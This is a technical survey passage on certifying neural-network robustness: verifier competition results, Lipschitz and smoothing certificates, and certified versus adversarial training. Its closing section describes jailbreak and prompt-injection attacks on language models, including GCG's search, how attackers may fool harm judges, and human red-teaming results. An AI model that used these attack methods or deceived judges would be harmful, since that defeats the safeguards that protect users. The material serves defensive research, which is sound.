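The yearly VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

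| Problem set | Networks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Logical formulas | one hidden layer encoding a 3-SAT formula | 100 of 100 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 17 convolutional layers | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
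| Certified-training networks | 7-layer convolutional networks | 38 of 60 |

In 2026, three tools solved all 186 checks on the collision-avoidance networks within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. α,β-CROWN proved many of the checks in about two seconds. The 2026 tools had modern graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

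The logical formulas have up to 100 variables, and the networks built from them use much the same construction as the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all of these instances, so such problems can sometimes be solved even though the general problem is NP-hard.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify, and the number of ReLUs that can switch within the perturbation budget matters more. α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 problem, with allowed changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

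These success rates are shares of the benchmark problems, not of all test images. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that a fast bound could certify, so the remaining problems are harder than average. But the CIFAR-100 networks had been trained with the help of that bound, which makes them easier to verify than most.

The certified-training set's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on the full test set of 10,000 images for each of six networks, all trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing. On the worst affected network, at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the solver certified 60.28% of the images and left 14.33% undecided, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

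### Can a verifier be wrong?

A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected because it was wrong or reported an error without a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype had 955 rejected answers, but NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, also had 94, and the winner had one. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged a related weakness in Reluplex, whose floating-point arithmetic could introduce rounding errors that their safeguards reduced but did not rule out.

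False proofs are hard to notice when no attack can find the adversarial examples that would expose them. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved 123. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark excludes most images on which PGD succeeds, so it may not reveal a verifier that issues false proofs. ACT's 200 results could be correct, but ten of its answers on other problems were rejected.

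Another problem set, SoundnessBench, addresses this by hiding adversarial examples where PGD has difficulty finding them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of its 60 problems, which shows that exact search can also work as an attack where gradient-based attacks fail. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that separate software can check.

### Lipschitz bounds

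A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change. If no score of a classifier can change by more than L times the size of the change to the input, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2L times that size. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

> margin / (2L),

which is the form that Finlay and colleagues use. If the margin is 1 and L is 10, the certified radius is 0.05.

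The certificate needs an upper bound on the true L. A standard way to get one is to multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices, since each norm limits how much its layer can stretch a change, and ReLUs never stretch one. But if each of 12 layers can stretch a change tenfold in its worst direction, the product is 10¹², even though the worst directions of successive layers rarely line up. For the networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, the product was between 10¹² and 10²³. With a margin of 1, even a product of 10¹² gives a certified radius of only 5 × 10⁻¹³, whereas one pixel level is about 4 × 10⁻³.

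Finlay and colleagues instead estimate L as the largest gradient norm they observe on the test images, which they report to be below 10. They take the sensible radii that follow as a sign that the estimate is accurate. But the true L is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, so the largest norm on the test images cannot exceed it and may be lower. Dividing by an L that is too small gives a radius that is too large, so these estimates do not certify robustness.

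The small network with the margin m(x) shows how badly this can go wrong. Because m is already the gap between two scores, the factor of 2 drops out. At x = 0, the margin is 1 and the slope has size 0.5, which would give a radius of 1/0.5 = 2. This is more than twice the true radius of 0.857, and it is the distance at which the misled attack reached the boundary earlier. The steepest slope anywhere is 4, which gives a valid radius of 0.25.

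A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L can be enough to show that a Lipschitz certificate is useless. Finlay and colleagues also state the certificate for the loss, which can rise by at most L·ε. On their most strongly regularised CIFAR-10 network, the largest observed gradient norm of the loss was 9.22, so L is at least 9.22. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the certificate therefore allows the loss to rise by at least 0.92. A prediction is guaranteed to be correct only when the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), so the certificate cannot cover a single image at that budget, yet the network withstood PGD on about 88% of them. A single constant for all inputs has to allow for the steepest point anywhere, even one far from the image being certified.

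### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far analyse the network's weights, which becomes harder as networks grow. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for a method that only needs to run the network. The method turns any classifier f into a classifier g. To classify an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the label that f gives most often.

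If f returns the top label with probability p, greater than one half, then g returns the same label for every change with an ℓ2 length below

> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the classifier on which an attacker would do best:

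1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p at the original image, the one that loses most from this move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For that classifier, the probability of the top label after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹.
4. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

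The argument requires no assumptions about f, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Smoothing's guarantee follows from a theorem about the noise, while the random defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on attackers failing to cope with the randomness.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from samples, which holds with high probability. Suppose f returns the top label for 900 of 1,000 noisy copies. The lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. The certificate in this example still has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whereas a deterministic verifier can be wrong only because of bugs or rounding.

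The number of samples also limits the largest radius one can certify. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, one can conclude only that p ≥ 0.933 at the same confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 copies, the bound rises to p ≥ 0.99993 and the radius to about 1.9, but a network that classifies 1,000 images per second would need 100 seconds to certify one image. Ordinary prediction with g also takes more computation than with f, because each prediction runs the network many times, though far fewer than a certificate requires.

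The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, so someone who certifies g but deploys the base classifier f to avoid sampling has no guarantee. Suppose f takes one input and is right everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11. At x = 0, f has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.5 lands in the misclassified interval less than 1% of the time, so p is about 0.992 and g has a certified radius of about 1.2.

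The guarantee is also much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Certifying that length with σ = 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.99975, under noise so strong that an ordinary network would make many mistakes. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to classify, so p falls.

### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to certify

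An adversarially trained network can be robust on an image even when every verifier fails to prove it. At a budget of 8/255, many of the ReLUs in a large network can switch between active and inactive within the allowed region. The relaxation replaces each of these ReLUs with a triangle, which adds slack. The slack widens the computed ranges in the next layer, so more ReLUs there appear undecided, and this repeats through the network. By the last layer, the lower bound on the margin may be far below zero even if the true minimum is well above zero. Splitting the problem into cases can tighten the bound, but the number of cases can double with each undecided ReLU, and a loose bound rules out few of them early.

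The vision transformers in the 2026 competition illustrate how difficult certification can be. They were trained mainly on PGD examples and tested with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. The benchmark excludes images that a fast bound can certify and images that PGD can attack successfully within 1,000 restarts. Of the 200 that remain, α,β-CROWN left 77 undecided after 100 seconds each. Most of these may well be robust, but neither the attack nor the verifier can show whether they are. The training method is only part of the reason, because transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

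Carlini and colleagues' solver finished far more often on their adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, so adversarial training does not necessarily make verification harder. But it doesn't aim to make networks easy to verify, and equally robust networks can differ in how hard they are to verify. Another problem set in the competition shows this with a program called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It replaces ReLUs that never switch with ones that do.

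For example, suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on and outputs z, so a verifier handles it exactly. The expression

> 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs can switch. At z = 2 the triangle relaxation now allows any output from 1.5 to 2.5, where before it allowed only 2.

The two versions of the network give the same answer on every image, so they have the same robust radius everywhere. PGD training evaluates a network only by its loss at the points the attack reaches, and the two versions have identical losses at those points. Training therefore doesn't favour the version that a verifier can certify.

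## Training networks so that they can be certified

Certified training makes networks easier to certify by putting a verifier's bound into the training loss. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point its attack found, but the true worst case may be higher. Certified training lowers a number that the worst-case loss provably cannot exceed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, place the two methods at opposite ends of one inequality:

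> loss at the attacked point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ provable upper bound.

To obtain the upper bound, a verifier takes each wrong label i and computes a number bᵢ. Whatever allowed change the attacker makes, the correct label's score stays at least bᵢ above that label's score. The training loss is then

> ln(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ)).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, except that it uses the guaranteed lead over each wrong label instead of the actual lead. If the loss on an image is below ln 2, every bᵢ is positive and the image has a certificate.

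The small network on which PGD went wrong earlier has a different loss under each method. Its margin is 2 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 2) − 4·ReLU(−x − 0.5), the input is x = 0, and the budget is 0.8.

| Method | Lowest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, started at x = 0 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Exact search | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Interval bounds | −0.6 | 1.04 |

The two kinds of training also change different weights. PGD ends at x = 0.8, where the second hidden unit is off, so the gradient for that unit's weight of 4 is zero and adversarial training doesn't change it. The interval bound, 2 − 2.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 4, depends on that weight. Lowering it from 4 to 1.5 raises the bound to 0.15, and interval arithmetic alone then certifies the input. But smaller weights also limit the functions the network can compute, so certified training often reduces accuracy.

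### From tight relaxations to interval bounds

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer against such a bound. They used a semidefinite relaxation, a kind of convex problem that is practical only for small networks. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise the test error above 35%. The same year, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained deeper networks with a fast approximation to the triangle relaxation and proved that the error was at most 5.8% at the same budget.

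Two other groups trained with interval bounds, the loosest of the common relaxations. This method, interval bound propagation or IBP, became the basis of most later work. It needs a gradual schedule, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe as follows:

1. Train on unaltered images for a few epochs.
2. Raise ε slowly from zero to its final value. The first version took hundreds of epochs to do this.
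3. Meanwhile, minimise κ times the loss on unaltered images plus (1 − κ) times the certified bound, and lower κ from 1 towards 0.

Without this schedule, the bounds on a new network are too wide to be useful. The width of a unit's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. With 100 inputs per unit and weights of average size 0.1, the intervals become ten times as wide at each layer, and 100,000 times as wide after five layers unless ReLUs cut off part of them. Later work shortened the schedule by choosing smaller starting weights and penalising the growth of the intervals.

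Loose bounds can still work because training adapts the network to them. Interval bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network, but *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) describes earlier findings that they come close to the best possible bounds on networks trained with IBP. Training achieves this by strongly constraining the weights and switching many units off.

### Why a tighter relaxation can train a worse network

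Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter relaxations were worse for training, even though they certify more images on a fixed network. They trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations and measured certified accuracy at a budget of 0.3. They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to a single ordinarily trained network, plotting the share of images certified against the budget, and taking the area under the curve.

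| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and CROWN is a forerunner of the method in α,β-CROWN.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that tightness itself cannot be at fault. With the same weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one does, so the best certified accuracy it can reach is at least as high. hBox is strictly tighter than interval bounds, yet training with it gave a certified accuracy 3.1 points lower. Gradient descent must therefore have found worse weights with hBox.

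They propose two reasons why the search goes wrong. One is that the bound is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. Suppose an undecided ReLU has an input z between −1 and u. CROWN uses 0 as the lower limit on the output if u is at most 1, and z if u is larger. When u rises from 1 to 1.001, the lowest output that the relaxation allows falls from 0 to −1. The gradient before the jump does not reflect this change. hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) have similar jumps.

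The other reason is sensitivity, since with some relaxations the bound depends on the weights so non-linearly that the gradient is a poor guide even to a small step. DeepZ has no jumps, so sensitivity is the remaining explanation for it. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the other relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

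The paradox depends on the norm and the budget. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) found that Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the tightest it compared, trained better networks than interval bounds for ℓ2 budgets and for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Wong and Kolter's relaxation is very tight when the budget ε is small and loosens as ε grows.

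Newer results also show this dependence on the budget. Kaulen and colleagues retuned plain IBP and CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP computes the final layer's bounds with a tighter relaxation and can shift back to interval bounds during training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best certified accuracies they list are 60.94% for CROWN-IBP and 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, they are 34.41% for CROWN-IBP and 35.35% for IBP.

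### Mixing attacks and bounds

PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so a mixture can come closer than either. One of the most successful mixtures, MTL-IBP, minimises

> (1 − w) · L_PGD + w · L_IBP,

where L_PGD is the loss at the point PGD found, L_IBP is the interval bound on the loss, and w is a number between 0 and 1. In the small network above, w = 0.27 gives 0.60, the true worst-case loss. The right weight differs between inputs and between networks, so developers have to find a good compromise by experiment.

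Other methods combine the two differently:

- SABR runs PGD and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point it found.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the errors partly cancel.
- AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced, replaces the PGD term in the mixture. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network so that its predictions on attacked images match the teacher's predictions on the unaltered ones.

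None of these losses is a true upper bound, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. The final certificates are still valid because a separate verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, checks each test image after training without relying on the training loss.

The weight on the interval bound can be very small. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the weight became too small to keep the network verifiable.

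Certified training also makes attacks more informative. Mao and colleagues counted how many units switched on or off across 50 noisy copies of each image. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, about a third as many units switched in an IBP-trained network as in an adversarially trained one. When fewer units switch, a verifier has fewer cases to check and PGD has a smoother loss to maximise.

### How the accuracies compare

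Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method, so their benchmark is a fair basis for comparison. The EDAC and IBP figures in the table below come from that benchmark. EDAC is a refinement of PGD adversarial training. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, who used the same architecture and built on the same software. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

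| Images and budget | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
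| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The true robust accuracy of the IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 must lie between 55.99% and 56.10%, while that of the EDAC network could be almost any value up to 72.42%.

The zeros are rough estimates, based on the verifier failing to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If it could certify a tenth of all images, it would still fail on all ten of a random sample about 35% of the time. But Mao and colleagues got the same result for every adversarially trained network in their benchmark, so the certified accuracies are probably very low.

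EDAC was more accurate than both certified methods on unaltered and attacked images in every setting. Plain PGD training was not always more accurate; at 8/255, for example, it reached 35.93% under attack, compared with 36.11% for SABR, although its accuracy on unaltered images was 26 points higher. The comparison also holds the network's size fixed, which hides an advantage of adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarial training improves considerably with larger networks and extra images. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because certified training with relaxations does not scale to it.

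SortNet, an architecture designed for certification, does somewhat better. Its layers cannot magnify a change to the input, and it has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 54.84%, still far below that of the adversarially trained networks.

### How much progress certified training has made

In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found much larger gaps for methods that use relaxations without mixed losses. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images and up to 15 points less accurate under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps were up to 35 points on unaltered images and 20 under attack. Certified training did better under attack only on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget.

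They also looked for causes, using artificial data with two classes on concentric spheres. The disadvantage of certified training grew as the budget increased and as the spheres moved closer together. It also grew when the attacker could choose from more directions, since some of these pointed more directly towards the other class. They attributed all three effects to units that can switch within the budget, because relaxations are loosest for these units.

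Mixed losses have since closed much of the gap at small budgets. In the table above, AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is 4 points below EDAC's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 2 points below on TinyImageNet. The comparison is approximate because the networks differ from those in the 2023 study, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that difference alone.

There has been hardly any progress at a perturbation size of 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark to find its best settings, then compared the full range of trade-offs between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.27%, though MTL-IBP was about 3 points more accurate on unaltered images. Older methods achieved some of the best trade-offs. Much of the progress reported at this perturbation size had come from comparing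 new methods with badly tuned old ones.

Tuning also changes the ranking at smaller perturbation budgets. Melis and colleagues report 28.19% as the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% with a better-tuned MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's 65.08% is still slightly ahead of the 64.54% that Kaulen and colleagues list for MTL-IBP.

All these figures may overstate the share of new images that would be certified, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. They set aside a fifth of the training images for this, which may account for part of the drop. Each certificate on a test image remains valid however the settings were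 chosen.

### Is a proof worth the lost accuracy?

The main argument for certified training is that it ends the cycle of proposed and broken defences. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that accuracy under attack depends on the attacks available at the time, and the record of broken defences is the best evidence for their position. If the verifier is correct, no future attack within the budget can lower the certified accuracy of 65.08% on those CIFAR-10 test images.

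Mangal and colleagues also argue that the loss of accuracy is not inevitable. If images with different labels are far enough apart, a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify. They see the most promise in training that limits the network's Lipschitz constant. But the theory shows only that such a classifier exists, and the stalled results at 8/255 suggest that it is difficult to train one with current methods.

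Defenders of adversarial training can point to its higher accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images matters a great deal if most users are not attackers. De Bartolomeis and colleagues report that practitioners prefer adversarial training, and Mangal and colleagues concede that certified defences are not widely used.

One can estimate how much by assuming the worst about adversarial training. Suppose every attack on the EDAC network succeeds, while the AD-CERT network withstands attacks on exactly the images for which it has certificates. If few inputs come from attackers, the EDAC network still gets more inputs right overall. The figures in the comparison table give these break-even points:

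| Images and budget | Unaltered accuracy lost with AD-CERT | Share of attacked inputs at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.7 points | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.0 points | 13% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 6.7 points | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.3 points | 41% |

On MNIST, training a network so that it can be certified reduces accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even under this extreme assumption, the certified network does better on average only if attackers supply more than two fifths of the inputs. A more realistic assumption would favour adversarial training even more. A new attack would have to lower the EDAC network's 42.48% accuracy under attack by more than 6.6 points to bring it below AD-CERT's certified accuracy. The MART network's accuracy fell that far below its 20-step PGD result, but that of Mądry and colleagues' network did not.

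This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong for a system where one error could cause an accident. Average accuracy also doesn't identify the images on which an adversarially trained network is safe. A certificate applies to a particular image, so a system can act on certified predictions and pass the rest to a person. The case for certified training is strongest in such systems, especially at small perturbation budgets. Adversarial training is usually the better choice when the goal is average accuracy and nobody will check individual certificates.

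### The label may already be wrong

A certificate shows that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer, but the answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, and emphasise that an adversarial example can have a certificate too. Their simplest illustration is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which makes it useless even though it has a certificate for every input.

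The linear classifier from the beginning, with score 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.6, shows how this can happen in an attack. It classifies (0.7, 0.2) correctly, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An attacker who moves the input by 0.15 to (0.55, 0.35) lowers the score to −0.35, which makes the classifier wrong. The nearest input with a different label is then 0.05 away, so a verifier can correctly certify the wrong answer up to that distance.

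Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem, because researchers know the labels and count only correct predictions. In deployment nobody knows the correct label, but a system can require a certificate for the full budget ε it is meant to withstand. No change of at most ε can then both alter the network's answer and pass the check, as with an exact version of Counter-Attack. With ε = 0.15, the system would refuse the altered input in the example, because that input's certificate reaches only 0.05.

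Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees the network's answer will not change if the attacker stays within the certified limit, ε. Their objection still applies if the network was wrong about the original input or the attacker exceeded ε. They conclude that only a missing certificate is a reliable signal, but this is too sceptical when the limit on the attacker is realistic.

They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn which regions contain no adversarial examples, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This matters most when attackers cannot see the network, because anyone who has the weights can run the verifier themselves.

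### Attacks outside the norm

Almost all the certificates discussed here cover only changes that are small in an ℓp norm, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2, but an attacker might rotate or shift the image instead. Moving a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, a change of 255 levels, though a person would hardly notice. A certificate for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel does not cover this shift. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead developers to neglect other protections.

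Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the norm-bounded attacker model is unrealistic, because real attackers can make other kinds of change and often cannot control every pixel. They defend ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, partly because nobody can formally define which images look alike to a person. This argument is reasonable for attackers who can alter pixels freely, since a network that fails under tiny changes is also vulnerable to anyone with more options. However, a system that meets this minimum requirement may still be insecure.

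### New inputs and real hardware

Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates certified accuracy on new inputs. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone makes AD-CERT's 65.08% uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, even if new images resemble the test images and nobody tuned the settings on the test set.

Mangal and colleagues therefore distinguish certifying a network on a test set from checking each new input and withholding the answer if the check fails. Checking each input provides the guarantee that users probably expect, but it also rejects harmless inputs. AD-CERT's network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 correctly classifies 53.69% of unaltered images and is certified robust on 35.84%, so the check would reject a third of its correct answers even if there were no attackers.

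Verification must also be fast. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours, and the same networks still offered the best compromises. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using long time limits to certify a few more images.

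Even a fast check can contain software errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this problem with a certifier that has itself been formally verified, though it can handle only a limited range of networks. The paper's CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of images correctly, about 30 points below the most advanced networks of a similar type, possibly because fully connected ReLU networks lack the capacity for this task.

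Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof of robustness. Suppose a verifier proves, for exact real numbers, that the correct label's score is always at least 10⁻⁹ above the others. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so if the scores are around 10, the deployed network may round two of them to the same value or put them in the wrong order. A verifier can guard against this by requiring a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error, but that error depends on the machine, as Szász and colleagues showed with their networks.

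## Adversarial training of language models

The methods described so far need numerical inputs that can change slightly, but a language model takes text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next token.

Most research on attacking these models concerns two threats. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt to get a harmful reply that the model would normally refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent (a model that can use tools) reads while working for somebody else.

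### What changes when the input is text

Image researchers limit the attacker to small changes because a large change can alter the correct label, for example by turning a cat into a dog. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks, since a model should never give a harmful reply, whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything. Without a limit, there is no robust radius to measure and no agreed region for the inner maximisation to search.

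The search is also harder. PGD can move a pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but an attacker must either replace a token or leave it alone, and so can't improve a prompt through small, continuous changes. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within the usual budget around a CIFAR-10 photograph. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that GCG, a well-known attack guided by gradients, takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model in each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token addition to a prompt. Adversarial training on images typically uses seven to ten gradient steps.

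Evaluators also have to judge whether a reply is harmful, because there is no wrong label to count, and they mostly leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and that attackers may be able to fool the judge. Simple rules can also fail. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that a standard rule that looks for a telltale word had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. The word often appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate".

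### A test with known answers

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the leading text attacks of the time on several models. The highest success rate was 84% against GPT-2, an early model without safety training, and 8% against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies. The lower rate meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to expose its vulnerabilities.

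To find out which, they built test cases known to have solutions. They tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each of several passages from Wikipedia and recorded how GPT-2 continued. After "Barack" it almost always writes "Obama", but an earlier opening bracket can make it write a closing bracket instead. The attacks then had to find any sequence that produced such a rare continuation, which about one sequence in a million does.

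Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-2, using only cases that had a solution. The stronger attack solved 11% of them and the weaker one 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 31% and 10%. Because the attacks failed on most cases even though solutions existed, their poor results against Vicuna were very weak evidence that it was robust. The task was harder than the one the attacks were designed for. The test also used only GPT-2, but Carlini and colleagues expected attacks that failed on GPT-2 to do no better on models with safety training.

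Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept pictures, using ordinary PGD on the pixels, and succeeded every time. These models turn a picture into internal vectors much like those they use for words, so the attacks showed that some inputs do lead to harmful replies. They conjectured that better text attacks would find such inputs too. The GCG attack appeared the same year. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 with only 20 added tokens.

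Automated attacks have improved since, mainly by using other language models to write and revise prompts, but they still miss many attacks that humans find. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Together, the humans found a working attack in every scenario of a selected set, while an automated search found one in 69% of them.

### Training on embeddings and activations

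Since searching over text is slow, many researchers move the search inside the model, where gradients work. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training runs PGD on these numbers. In the form that *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes, the objective is roughly

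> minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, E(x) + δ) over all allowed δ ] + a utility loss.

Here E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful prompt x, and L is high when a harmful reply is likely. The utility loss preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests.

The region that PGD searches may contain no text other than the original. Suppose a word has the embedding (0.2, 0.5) and the nearest other word has (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.5 away in the ℓ2 norm. With a budget of 0.3, the search cannot reach the second word. A large enough budget would include it, but if training only perturbs the tokens already in the prompt, the search still cannot reach a version of the prompt with an extra sentence.

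If the region contained every text an attacker might use, its maximum loss would be at least as high as the loss on any of those texts. But PGD may not find that maximum, so even then a low training loss would not guarantee a low loss on those texts.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence from 2025 that training on adversarial suffixes of one length also protects against quadratically longer ones.

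Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applies the method to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) perturbs activations at the fourth layer of a Llama 2 model. It explains that the aim is to expose a weakness without knowing which input would trigger it. The search covers activations close to those that the training prompts produce. Some of the activations it covers may not correspond to any text, and an unfamiliar prompt may produce activations far from all of them.

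### Prompts that the training set leaves out

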